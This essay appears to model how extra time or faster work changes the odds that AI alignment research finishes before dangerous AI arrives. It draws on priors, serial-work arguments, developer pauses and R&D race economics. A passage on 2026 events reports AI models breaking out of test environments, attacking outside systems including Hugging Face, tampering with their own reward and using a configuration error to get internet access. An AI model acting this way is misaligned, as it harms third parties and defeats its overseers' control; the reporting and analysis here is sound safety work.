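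People may be able to estimate the margin better near the end. If they could tell that both dates were close, and the margin had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of six months, finishing a month earlier would raise the chance of finishing in time by about 6.6 percentage points. Until then, a project's backers can judge it only by how much time it is likely to save and how likely the margin is to be small enough for that time to matter.

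## How much work alignment needs, and whether it is one quantity

Much of the uncertainty about the completion date comes from the work requirement, W, which nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten. A bell curve represents this uncertainty poorly, because someone who thinks W could be 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years needs a distribution that gives serious weight to both.

In the Global Priorities Project's 2014 paper *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Owen Cotton-Barratt considered problems that people need to solve only once and that are unlike any whose difficulty they know. His examples included building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. He treated each problem as the basic model treats alignment, as a fixed but unknown amount of work that achieves nothing until it is complete.

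### Equal chances for every doubling

People who know nothing about the scale of a problem should hold the same beliefs whether they count the work in hours or in years. This requirement leads to a power law, which becomes a Pareto distribution after *z* units of work without success. The chance that the next unit succeeds is then α/*z*, where the constant α determines how much weight very large amounts of work get.

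Most people know a little more than nothing, so Cotton-Barratt also gave a looser version. He expected a reasonable person's distribution to be smooth and to put no more than about 30% of its probability on any range from X to 10X. Drawn with W on a logarithmic scale, such a curve is nowhere very far from flat. He therefore approximated it with a flat one between the lowest plausible value, *x*, and the highest, *y*. This is a log-uniform distribution, and it makes the chance of success after *z* units of work

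ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Suppose W lies between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, with a third of the probability in each factor of ten. (So much probability in each factor of ten makes this range slightly narrower than Cotton-Barratt's condition allows.) Every doubling of total work within the range then adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. For example, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 adds as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000.

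If a field of constant size has worked for 60 months, a 61st month adds 0.24 points, whatever the field's size, provided the total stays between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years. That figure applies to someone planning before the work starts. Researchers who have already done 500 researcher-years and know that they have not succeeded can rule out every value of W below 500, which raises the gain from the next month to 0.31 points.

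In a growing field, the chance of finishing in a given year need not fall over time. If the total work done grows by 20% a year, it doubles every 3.8 years, so the probability of completion rises by about 2.6 percentage points each year. The probability density of the completion date is then constant, so a month can add at most 0.22 points if the deadline is independent of the completion date. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a month added 0.61 points. People who do not know the order of magnitude of W should therefore expect less from a month than people who can date completion to within a few years of the likely deadline.

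In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt calculated the value of one extra unit of spending. He used the basic model's rule to find how much time the spending would save, then multiplied that by the benefit of having the solution a year sooner. For fusion, he assumed annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1 trillion a year, and an even chance of success by the time people have spent 100 times as much as today. He got a return of $22 on each dollar.

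The difficulty of the problem enters his formula only as a logarithm, so large errors in estimating it have a limited effect on the result. For example, raising the upper limit on W from 100,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years lowers the value of a doubling from 10 points to 7.5.

### Where the logarithm goes wrong

Planners who replace the range with one best guess can make much larger errors. Suppose a planner believes W is exactly 1,000 researcher-years and the field will have done 990 by the deadline. A project that adds another 20 then appears certain to prevent catastrophe, but under the log-uniform prior it raises the chance of success by 0.29 percentage points.

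A single guess at W can also make useful work look pointless. If the planner is sure that W is 5,000 and expects the field to do only 1,000, doubling the field's output seems to achieve nothing. Under the prior, the same doubling raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points.

The assumption of logarithmic returns also fails when people know something about the structure of the problem. Cotton-Barratt's example is a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that is repetitive and certain to require 1,000 units of work. The total can't be less than 1,000, and much of the probability may lie just above it. Vaccination against COVID was like this. A commenter on a 2022 post about tractability observed that nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when the disease appeared, yet going from $1 million to $2 million would not have supplied billions of people. Going from $100 billion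 to $200 billion might have. If alignment ends with a long period of routine testing, early doublings will be worth less than the formula implies.

Cotton-Barratt's prior also assumes that a solution exists. When a reader of the Global Priorities Project essay raised this, the reply was to multiply the value of the work by the probability that the problem is solvable. That probability should fall as the work continues without success. Someone who starts out 80% sure that alignment is solvable, but otherwise holds the prior above, should be 57% sure after 10,000 researcher-years without a solution.

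A little evidence suggests that returns to research are logarithmic. The 2022 post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* says that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year. Since the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially, each doubling of their effort would settle a similar share of conjectures. If the percentage refers to conjectures that are still open, the pattern fits a Pareto distribution better than a flat one, but the two are hard to tell apart over a few doublings.

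The record covers many conjectures of different difficulty, so it supports a wide prior for a problem picked at random from among them. Alignment may not belong with them, because a conjecture is a precise statement and alignment researchers do not agree on exactly what they have to prove or build.

The same post uses a baseline of a 10% chance of success per doubling, and argues that most problems people seriously consider are within a factor of ten of that. One exception is a problem that nobody knows how to attack, such as teleportation. A commenter pointed out that MIRI had described alignment similarly, saying it saw no promising way to approach the core of the problem. Anyone who agrees with MIRI should expect the next doubling to add much less than 10 percentage points to the chance of success.

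### A bad idea or a hard problem

A researcher whose method hasn't worked after five years may be using the wrong method, or the right one on a problem that takes fifty. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who can't tell which. The solver can think of a new approach at any time, at a fixed cost, and divides a limited amount of effort among the approaches thought of so far. Some approaches are valid and the rest will never work. Effort on a valid approach produces a breakthrough at a random time, which comes sooner on average if the problem is easy.

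If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to work on one approach for a certain time, give it up, think of another, and never go back. When the difficulty is unknown, the solver should sometimes return to an abandoned approach, because a later failure changes how the solver should interpret the earlier one.

In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach works twice as fast on an easy problem. After the solver spends 1.06 units of time on the first approach without success, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is valid at 41% and the chance that the problem is hard at 60%. The solver then spends the same amount of time on a second approach, also without success, and the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%. The chance that the first approach is valid also rises, to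 43%, because a hard problem would explain why a valid approach had produced nothing. The solver therefore works on both approaches for a while before thinking of a third.

If hard problems can be solved, Wu's solver never stops trying new approaches. After enough failure, it becomes convinced that all existing approaches are flawed. Working on a flawed approach teaches it nothing about the problem's difficulty, so its estimate of the difficulty drifts back to its starting value, and a new approach seems worth the effort again. If hard problems are impossible, the solver eventually stops adding approaches and keeps working on the ones it has.

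For alignment, this weakens the assumption that every researcher-year counts the same, because a year spent on a flawed approach completes none of W, and nobody can tell at the time. Funding arrangements can add to this waste. Wu also considers an entrepreneur who shares the reward for success with an investor, and finds that the entrepreneur spends too long on each approach and tries too few new ones.

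In Wu's model, all approaches look equally promising at the start, and the solver recognizes success immediately. Alignment researchers have more information when they choose an approach, but they may have much more trouble recognizing success.

### An estimate that alignment is a tenth done

Another way to estimate W is to compare alignment with other projects. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of possible difficulties with five labels: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo program, P vs. NP and impossible. (P vs. NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay posted on LessWrong in early 2026, tried to put amounts of work on that scale.

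| Project | Estimated person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | about 1700–1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 1903–1972 |
| P vs. NP, still unsolved | 3,000–6,000 | the past 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment, unfinished | 3,600–27,000 | 2001–2026 |

These figures are rough estimates from chatbots. Several runs of Claude and ChatGPT gave different answers for alignment, so the essay uses the lowest and highest, which have a geometric mean of about 10,000 person-years. It then compares how far the other projects had come after a similar amount of work. At 10,000 person-years, steam-engine safety was in the 1880s and nearly finished. Rocketry was in about 1950, when engineers in the United States had test-fired captured German V-2s and were starting to design an improved version.

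The essay places alignment behind where steam engines were and probably ahead of where rocketry was. Its author's gut feeling is that alignment may be about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding routine detailed work. With 10,000 person-years done, 10% implies that W is about 100,000.

If the field's total work grows by 20% a year, as the essay assumes, it will reach ten times its present size in about 12.6 years, or late 2038. If the number of researchers grew by 50% a year instead, that would take about 7.5 years. If the field is already 20% done rather than 10%, the times are 8.8 and 5.7 years. These dates depend only on the fraction done and the growth rates, so the large uncertainty about the absolute amount of work done so far doesn't affect them. The fraction affects them a great deal, and the essay's estimate of it rests on the author's gut feeling.

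Historical comparisons leave a wide range for W, the total work alignment needs. If alignment needed as much work as steam-engine safety, the 10,000 person-years done so far would be between a third and two thirds of the total. If it needed as much as rocketry, they would be about 0.3%. If every doubling between those two totals were equally likely, the median W would be around 280,000 person-years, and alignment would be about 4% done.

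Most of the steam-engine figure is 10,000 to 20,000 person-years of boiler inspection. The essay's table attributes this to 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, but multiplying those numbers gives 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. Unless the average number of inspectors was well below 500, the total for steam engines should be much higher.

A commenter objected that a person-year of research achieves more in the 2020s than in the 1800s, because results spread faster and tools are better. The author replied that the 10% estimate relies mostly on the past five years of alignment progress, which already benefited from those advantages. That is a fair defense, but it means the comparison with steam engines and rockets contributes little to the estimate.

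Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thinks the range should stay wide. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that alignment could still be as difficult as the Apollo program, and that researchers have seen little evidence against this. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* measures difficulty by which techniques would be enough, not by how much work people must do. It warns that strategies that are necessary if alignment is easy could be dangerous if it is hard. If so, some research that counts towards a small W would not help with a large one, or would set people back.

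P vs. NP shows another limit of counting person-years. By these estimates, mathematicians have spent less time on it than engineers spent making steam engines safe, yet hiring a hundred thousand people would not solve it. Few people are qualified to work on it, and it may need an idea that nobody has had.

### Steps that must follow one another

Since 2022, alignment researchers have debated an example that separates work many people can share from work they cannot. In the example, alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join in.

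A field of 184 people could assign one person to each of the four long pieces and spread the rest of the work over the remaining 180. The 180 would finish in five years and the four in 25. Dividing 1,000 researcher-years by 184 people, as the basic model does, gives 5.4 years, which is almost 20 years too short.

The basic model happens to be right for a field of 40 people, because 36 of them can do the shared work in 25 years, just as the other four finish the long pieces. Adding a researcher brings completion forward only if the field has fewer than 40. In a larger field, a tool that speeds up only the shared work doesn't help either. In the field of 184, the people doing the shared work could wait until year 20 to start without delaying completion.

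The completion date therefore depends on the longest chain of serial steps, which project managers call the critical path. If a second chain takes 20 years, cutting the 25-year pieces to ten years would save only five years, because the second chain would then be the longest. Automated research faces the same limit unless it speeds up the steps in the longest chain.

People rarely know which chain is the longest, so work on chains that seem shorter also has some value. A month saved on a chain brings completion forward by an average of one month times the probability that the chain turns out to be the longest. Suppose two chains have expected lengths of 25 and 20 years, and their lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of five years. The chain expected to be shorter has a 24% chance of taking longer, so a month saved on it brings completion forward by about a week on average.

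Bringing the deadline closer does much more harm when some of the work is serial. In the example, if AGI is 26 years away, the research finishes with a year to spare. A project that completed all 900 years of shared work at once, which is 90% of the total, but brought AGI forward by two years would still make the research a year late. Researchers who justify such projects on the grounds that the projects advance alignment more than capabilities are treating alignment as a single total.

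The case for delaying the deadline is also stronger if some alignment work has to be done in sequence. Once the field has enough people for the work that can be divided among them, adding another researcher doesn't bring completion any closer, but a month's delay still allows another month of work on the longest sequence of dependent steps.

The philosopher Toby Ord used the term *serial depth* in a 2014 essay about when to work on existential risks, and counted it as a reason to start some work early. Hiring can make up for a late start on work that can be divided among people, but not on a chain of 25 one-year steps that must be done in order.

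People disagree about how much alignment work is serial. Those who think much of it is serial cite theories such as general relativity, which seemed to require one person to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts. They also argue that fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, which only a new generation with better training can replace. If alignment needs three such changes, they think even 25 years would be fast. They accept that other work, such as studying an AI system's behavior, is easy to divide among many people.

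Critics reply that these examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually serial. Engineering is easier to divide, as rapid technical progress during wars suggests. If a collection of practical methods can make the first dangerous systems safe, the longest chain of dependent steps may be short. The other side answers that engineers can divide a problem only once somebody has specified it, and that nobody has yet specified the alignment problem.

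One participant asked whether building AGI also has a serial part. If it does, research that also helps with AGI brings the deadline forward only if it shortens the longest chain of steps that must be done in order to build AGI. A safety paper that saves AI companies work they could easily have split among more people would then do little harm. The 25-year example leaves this out, and so overstates the danger of some research that helps with both alignment and AGI.

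Nate Soares of MIRI has claimed that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning roughly that adding more of them does not shorten the work in proportion. More researchers could still help in the way that extra approaches help Wu's solver. Suppose each researcher follows a separate idea for 25 years, and each idea has an independent 20% chance of working. One researcher has a 20% chance of success in year 25, and ten have an 89% chance that at least one of them succeeds, but none will finish before then. An eleventh raises the chance to 91%. The speed-up formula would value the eleventh researcher at zero, because it counts only time saved.

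### When stronger systems need more work

So far W has not depended on how capable the AI is. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* gives a reason to doubt this. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built the first steam-powered vehicle. Earlier steam engines were stationary and pumped water, so nobody had needed to think about brakes. Cugnot left them out and allegedly drove into a wall. By analogy, people could fix every fault they find in weaker AI systems and still lack something that only a superintelligence requires.

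A commenter replied that AI developers would probably reach superintelligence by building many successively larger versions of a familiar design. A new kind of failure is possible at each step, but that does not make one likely at the last step, especially if the previous few went well.

If W rises with capability, the basic model still works for a single deadline, because only the value of W for systems at the dangerous level matters. But if developers keep building stronger systems after the deadline, researchers can fall behind. Suppose that by the deadline they have done 50% more work than they needed, and that their total grows by 20% a year while W grows by 30%. W overtakes their total after about five years. Some researchers hope that aligned AI systems will by then be doing enough of the work to keep the total above W.

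Some research may also be impossible until AI systems are close to dangerous. People at AI companies have used this to justify advancing capabilities, adding that talent and money will arrive once the danger is obvious. Their critics reply that very few calendar years will then be left for serial work.

Even if researchers can divide this late work freely among themselves, it limits what an early start can achieve. In the earlier example, a field of 100 people has 1,000 researcher-years of work to do. If 400 of those need systems that appear only two years before the deadline, the field can do only 200 of the 400 in time, however early it finishes the other 600. Doing all 400 would require twice as many people for those two years, or two more years between the systems' arrival and the deadline.

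## Whether the deadline is sharp and fixed

The danger from unfinished research would probably build up over months or years, not all at once as the basic model assumes. To allow for that, let *g*(M) be the probability of catastrophe at a margin of M. It falls from *u* when the research is hopelessly late to *v* when it is comfortably early, and the total risk is its average over all the margins that might occur:

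risk = ∫ *g*(m) × f_M(m) dm.

A speed-up of δ turns a margin of *m* into *m* + δ, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from *g*(m) to *g*(m + δ). For a small δ, this reduction is δ times the steepness of the fall at *m*, which is −*g*′(m). Averaging over the possible margins gives

gain ≈ δ × ∫ −*g*′(m) × f_M(m) dm.

The steepness adds up to *u* − *v* over the whole fall, so the gain is (*u* − *v*) × δ times a weighted average of the density of the margin, with the most weight where the risk falls fastest. If the deadline is sharp, all the weight is at M = 0, which gives the earlier formula.

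Suppose the risk falls in a straight line, from 100% when the research is *k* years late to zero when it is *k* years early. The value of a little more time then depends on the average density of the margin M over that window, which is P(−*k* ≤ M ≤ *k*) / 2*k*. In the example where researchers expect to finish in year 10 and expect the deadline in year 8, the margin has a 14.6% chance of lying within a year of zero. With *k* = 1, the average density is therefore 7.3 percentage points a year, compared with 7.4 at zero itself, so an extra month is still worth about 0.61 points.

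The table gives the value of a month, in percentage points, for wider windows and for two cases discussed earlier. In the last column, people can tell that both dates are close, and the margin has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of six months.

| Risk falls over | Completion expected in year 10 | Completion expected in year 20 | Both dates close |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time (sharp deadline) | 0.61 | 0.037 | 6.6 |
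| 1 year either side | 0.61 | 0.039 | 4.0 |
| 3 years either side | 0.58 | 0.048 | 1.4 |
| 5 years either side | 0.54 | 0.067 | 0.8 |
| 10 years either side | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.4 |

A gradual fall makes little difference in the first column because the density of the margin hardly changes within a few years of zero. In the last column, the density has a peak narrower than even a window of one year either side. For a field that expects to finish in year 20, a gradual fall raises the value of a month, since finishing ten years late is much more likely than finishing on time and would no longer be hopeless.

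Gradualness also matters if the risk never falls very far. If it drops from 90% to 60% within a year of the deadline and stays there, a month is worth 0.18 points. If the risk instead begins to fall only once the research is complete, and then halves with every further ten years of margin, a month is worth 0.16 points because the risk falls so slowly.

### Results that help before the work is complete

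If partial results give partial protection, most of the fall in risk may come before the research is complete, rather than being centered on a margin of zero. Suppose research that is four or more years late gives no protection, and the risk falls steadily from there to zero for research that is exactly on time. The total risk in the year-10 example is then 50% instead of 66%. A month is worth 0.65 points, slightly more than before, because the researchers expect to be two years late and the risk now falls fastest around there.

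Some evidence from 2026 suggests that unfinished research helps. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which an AI model facing very hard hacking tasks could cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while the newer model, Astra, never tried it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports an experiment in the other direction. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the company's public models that took the same cybersecurity tests behaved as badly. Repairing faulty training tasks therefore seems to remove some danger, though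 nobody claims that it solves alignment.

Both companies were testing their own models for a kind of behavior they already knew about, and partial protection against known failures may do much less against new ones. In September, after OpenAI had published its results, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

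### Many deadlines

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (March 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the problem differently. Each developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a *safety range*, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the safety range as both change.

He compares this to exploring a dark cave that contains toxic slime. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to see it, and the patience to stand still until it melts. The lamp represents safety progress, which extends the safety range. The flashlight represents risk evaluation, and the patience represents *capability restraint*, the ability to hold back from building something unsafe.

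Carlsmith notes that safe deployment is a matter of degree, but thinks the picture works for any fixed standard, such as a maximum probability of failure. A developer that accepts a 10% chance of failure has a wider safety range than one that accepts 1%.

In this model, each level of capability has its own deadline, when the frontier reaches it, and a completion date, when the safety range reaches it. The margin for each level is the time from its completion date to its deadline. People are safe only if no margin is negative, so safety depends on the smallest margin. Finishing all safety work earlier by a small amount of time δ raises the probability of safety by about δ times the density of the smallest margin at zero.

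Suppose each level has an expected margin of two years in the researchers' favor, with a standard deviation of five years, and the margins are independent. With one level, the chance of safety is 66%, and an extra month raises it by 0.61 percentage points. With two levels, the chance falls to 43%, but an extra month adds 0.80 points because it could prevent failure at either level. With five levels, a month adds only 0.57 points because some other level will probably fail anyway. The same companies and researchers affect every level, so the real margins would tend to be correlated, which would bring these values closer to the single-deadline result.

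General methods gain an advantage over fixes that work for one generation of systems. In the case with two levels, saving a month on only one level is worth 0.40 points, half as much as saving a month on both.

The series of dangers may also continue long after the first AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, including takeover by misaligned systems, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that do what their users intend. They point out that these risks could arise at different stages, and that disasters could still follow a first AGI that caused none. Alignment research would do little about preventive war, so counting such dangers also raises *v*, the risk that remains after the research is finished.

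### Developers who wait

If every developer held back until the safety research was done, the deadline would never arrive first. Finishing the research a month earlier would then bring deployment forward by up to a month, but it wouldn't reduce the risk of being late. If developers have a probability *q* of holding back in this way, regardless of the margin, the value of a speed-up falls to (1 − *q*) times what it was. In the year-10 example with *q* at 50%, finishing a month earlier is worth 0.31 points.

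A limited wait works quite differently. If developers will wait for a time L and then go ahead regardless, the research fails only when it is late by more than L. The gain from a speed-up is then

δ × f_M(−L).

With L at one year, the risk drops from 66% to 58%. A month is then worth 0.65 percentage points, slightly more than before, because the researchers are more likely to be about a year late than exactly on time. The value of a month would fall by half only if developers were willing to wait about eight years.

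Developers might also wait for only part of any shortfall. If the deadline is sharp, this does not lower the risk, because research that would have been two years late is still one year late. With the four-year fall described above, waiting for half the shortfall lowers the total risk from 50% to 36%, and the value of a month from 0.65 to 0.56 points.

### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on, the world might not be safer.

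That summer, models from both companies broke into real computer systems during tests. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Both companies then stopped some of their training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Anthropic later delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

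| Company | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on August 18 | Some research, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | "Several weeks", disclosed on August 31 | Other training |
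| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until October 1 | Security tests with teams of AI agents |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |

These pauses show that developers sometimes wait for safety work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused its largest run while it tested its safeguards and collected more evidence of alignment, and restarted the run once new safety requirements were in place. If OpenAI's engineers had met those requirements a week sooner, the run would presumably have restarted a week sooner. The engineers could have moved on to other safety problems, but the company would not have trained its model any more safely.

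Anthropic attached a similar condition to its later delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

The pauses were short, however. If the whole field had stopped capabilities work for two weeks while alignment research continued, the risk in the year-10 example would have fallen by 0.28 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, the 11-day pause reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* would have lowered the risk by 0.22 points, and a six-week pause would lower it by 0.85.

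The real effects were probably smaller, because neither company stopped everything. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research would make up for some but not all of the six-week delay. But his company also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Such transfers can help finish the alignment work sooner as well as delay the deadline.

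The competing labs did not pause together. Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training, making it the "second leading AI lab" to do so (Nolan, 2026). It told Axios that it had wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The two pauses probably overlapped, but each company was responding mainly to its own incidents. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay in November, OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

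The deadline arrives when any developer builds a dangerous system, so a pause by one company delays it only if that company would have been first, and only until the next company builds one. If the leader is three weeks ahead, its six-week pause delays the deadline by at most three weeks, which cuts the benefit from 0.85 points to 0.42. Anthropic similarly distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from pacing across the whole field, which it says requires coordination between government and industry.

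Competition also seems to limit how long a company will wait. Amodei had recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, but Anthropic began with 14 days. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. If four more generations of models come before the deadline, waiting 14 days with each would delay it by at most eight weeks, compared with almost a year for waits of 90 days.

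If developers will wait six weeks at most, the value of a month is 0.62 points, almost unchanged. Developers may wait longer when the danger is greater, and OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard. But Anthropic's reversal in February shows that a company can withdraw such a promise before it has to keep it. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that developers will wait as long as necessary, and otherwise expects them to wait a few weeks at most, should value a month at about 0.5 points.

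If developers will pause only for a limited total time, they should choose when to do it. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith, like Larsen and colleagues, favors waiting until AI can greatly help with safety research. His "sweet spot" for a pause ends when AI becomes able to disempower humanity. He adds that the willingness to pause may not be a fixed budget, because early pauses give people practice and make later ones seem more realistic. Events in 2026 fit that possibility slightly better than they fit a fixed budget. Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning in the summer, then later delayed a whole pretraining run and said that no incident had prompted the delay.

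### Safety work that brings the deadline closer

Alignment research can also hasten the deadline. Suppose a result brings the deadline forward by κ months for every month it brings completion forward. The margin then grows by only (1 − κ) months, and the value of the speed-up shrinks in proportion. If κ is one third, a one-month speed-up is worth 0.41 points instead of 0.61. If κ is greater than 1, the result does more harm than good.

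Hobbhahn and Räuker, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe several ways alignment research might speed up capabilities. Alignment researchers who work with the most advanced models may stumble on a more efficient way to train them or to run the computers. Even if they keep the method secret, the result can show competitors what is possible. The post does not settle on one policy, partly because companies are most likely to adopt safety methods that also perform well.

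They estimated from a rough keyword search that about 1 in 100 AI papers in 2021 concerned safety, which matches Linch's guess about the sizes of the two fields. By his reasoning, a by-product would cancel the benefit of a result only if it saved capabilities researchers about 100 times as much labor as the result saved alignment researchers. Few papers would do that by helping one team, but a training method that the whole industry adopts could.

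Safety work can also hasten deployment without making AI more capable. Suppose a company would refuse to deploy a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe but would accept 5%. Research that lowers the risk from 20% to 5% then leads the company to deploy, and people face a 5% risk they would otherwise have avoided. If a less cautious competitor would have deployed the system at 20%, the research instead lowers the risk by 15 percentage points.

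Which case applies depends on whether the least careful developer able to build the system would use the research, and on the kind of research. Work that makes today's products more reliable is commercially useful now, so companies have reason to do it anyway, and it may attract more money to AI. Theoretical work that matters only for much more powerful systems gives companies little reason to fund it or to release anything sooner. Its κ is probably close to zero, though researchers may find it harder to tell whether they are completing any of W.

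## Patent races and other economic models of research under a deadline

The models described so far fix the pace of research in advance. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how a firm should choose its pace when it does not know how much work a project needs or whether a rival will finish first. Like models of the alignment race, theirs include an amount of work, a completion date, and an event that makes finishing late worthless.

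### Choosing how fast to work

Lucas (1971), in *Optimal Management of a Research and Development Project*, considered a project that costs money until it is complete and pays only then. He worked through four cases, with the completion time either known or random and spending either fixed or chosen by the firm. Higher spending brought completion closer.

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, restated and extended the case in which the firm knows exactly how much progress it needs. In their model, doubling a year's spending less than doubles that year's progress. The firm should spend more as the project nears completion, because money spent later costs less in today's terms. For example, if progress is proportional to the square root of spending, spending should grow at twice the interest rate. At 5% interest, it rises by a factor of about 1.6 over five years. With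 no interest, the firm should spend the same amount each year.

Kamien and Schwartz came closest to modelling the alignment race. In 1971 they studied a firm that does not know how much effort its project needs, and in 1972 one that knows the cost of finishing by any date but may lose to a rival. *Risky R & D with Rivalry* (1974) combines both uncertainties. The firm has one probability distribution for the effort required, which corresponds to W, and another for the date on which a rival finishes, which corresponds to T. It collects a reward only if it finishes first, and it stops spending once either firm finishes.

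They found that a firm that starts such a project should raise its spending until somebody succeeds. The threat of a rival can keep a firm from starting, but it never makes the firm give up partway. If the spending paths with and without rivals cross, the threat also leads the firm to spend less in the early stages and more in the later ones, but they could not prove that the paths cross.

A firm has a reason to spend less early, because it keeps whatever it has not yet spent if a rival wins. When the firm knows how much work is needed and the rival's hazard rate is constant, the hazard rate adds to the interest rate. With the same square-root returns, 5% interest and a 10% yearly hazard, spending would rise by a factor of 4.5 over five years.

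This reason disappears if losing the race means catastrophe, because unspent money is then worthless. If a funder has a fixed budget that earns no interest, knows how much work alignment needs, and cares only about finishing before the deadline, it will finish soonest by spending at a constant rate, whatever the hazard rate.

If the amount of work is unknown, the funder may even want to spend most at the start. In *Optimal expenditure patterns for risky R&D projects with time-dependent returns*, Messica and David revisited Lucas's model with a constant completion rate and a reward that depends on the date, and found that the best spending plan has a similar shape over time to the expected reward. For alignment, the expected reward falls over time because the deadline is more likely to have passed.

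Kamien and Schwartz also assumed that the chance of success from the next unit of effort never falls as effort accumulates. Under Cotton-Barratt's prior for problems of unknown difficulty, that chance falls over most of the prior's range. If W is log-uniform between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, the chance that the next researcher-year completes the work is 1 in 690 after 100 researcher-years without success, and 1 in 23,000 after 10,000. It starts to rise only after about 37,000.

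Grossman and Shapiro showed that when this chance falls, a firm may cut its spending for a time, or abandon the project once the prize multiplied by the chance no longer covers the cost of further progress. A firm that abandons a project loses nothing more, but people who abandoned alignment research would still face the deadline unless they also stopped AI development.

They also found that a firm always prefers a risky project to a safe one that needs the same progress on average. The same is true of the alignment race if the deadline has a constant hazard. If the hazard is 10% a year, research that takes exactly ten years has a 37% chance of finishing in time, while research equally likely to take five or fifteen years has a 41% chance. In the earlier example with two bell curves, risk helped only researchers who expected to be late. With a constant hazard it helps everyone, because finishing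 five years early raises the chance of success by more than finishing five years late lowers it.

### Races without memory

Most early patent-race models used a simpler description of research. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) and in Lee and Wilde (1980), a firm's chance of success at any moment depends on what it is doing now, not on how long it has been trying, so the time to success follows an exponential, or memoryless, distribution. *Rivalry and the Timing of Innovation* (Fethke and Birch, 1982) described this as the usual assumption in the literature and offered an alternative for races with many rivals.

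Suppose alignment succeeds at a constant rate *a* and the deadline arrives at a constant rate *c*, independently. Alignment comes first with probability

*a* / (*a* + *c*).

If *a* is 10% a year and *c* is 15%, that is 40%. Now give the researchers a head start of a month. They have about a 0.83% chance of succeeding during it, and this changes the outcome only if the deadline would otherwise have come first, which has a 60% chance. The head start is therefore worth 0.5 percentage points. In general, a short head start is worth

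*ac* / (*a* + *c*)

per year, which is also what the overlap integral gives for two exponential distributions.

In this race, a closer deadline always makes a head start more valuable. If *c* rises to 50% a year, a month's head start is worth 0.69 percentage points. At the same hazard, it was worth only 0.03 points when the project was certain to take ten years. The values differ because a memoryless project has the same chance of a breakthrough on its first day as on any other.

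Under this assumption, if a field has a 10% chance of success each year, the expected wait is ten years at the start and still ten years after thirty years of failure. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is not really a race, because nobody can pull ahead.

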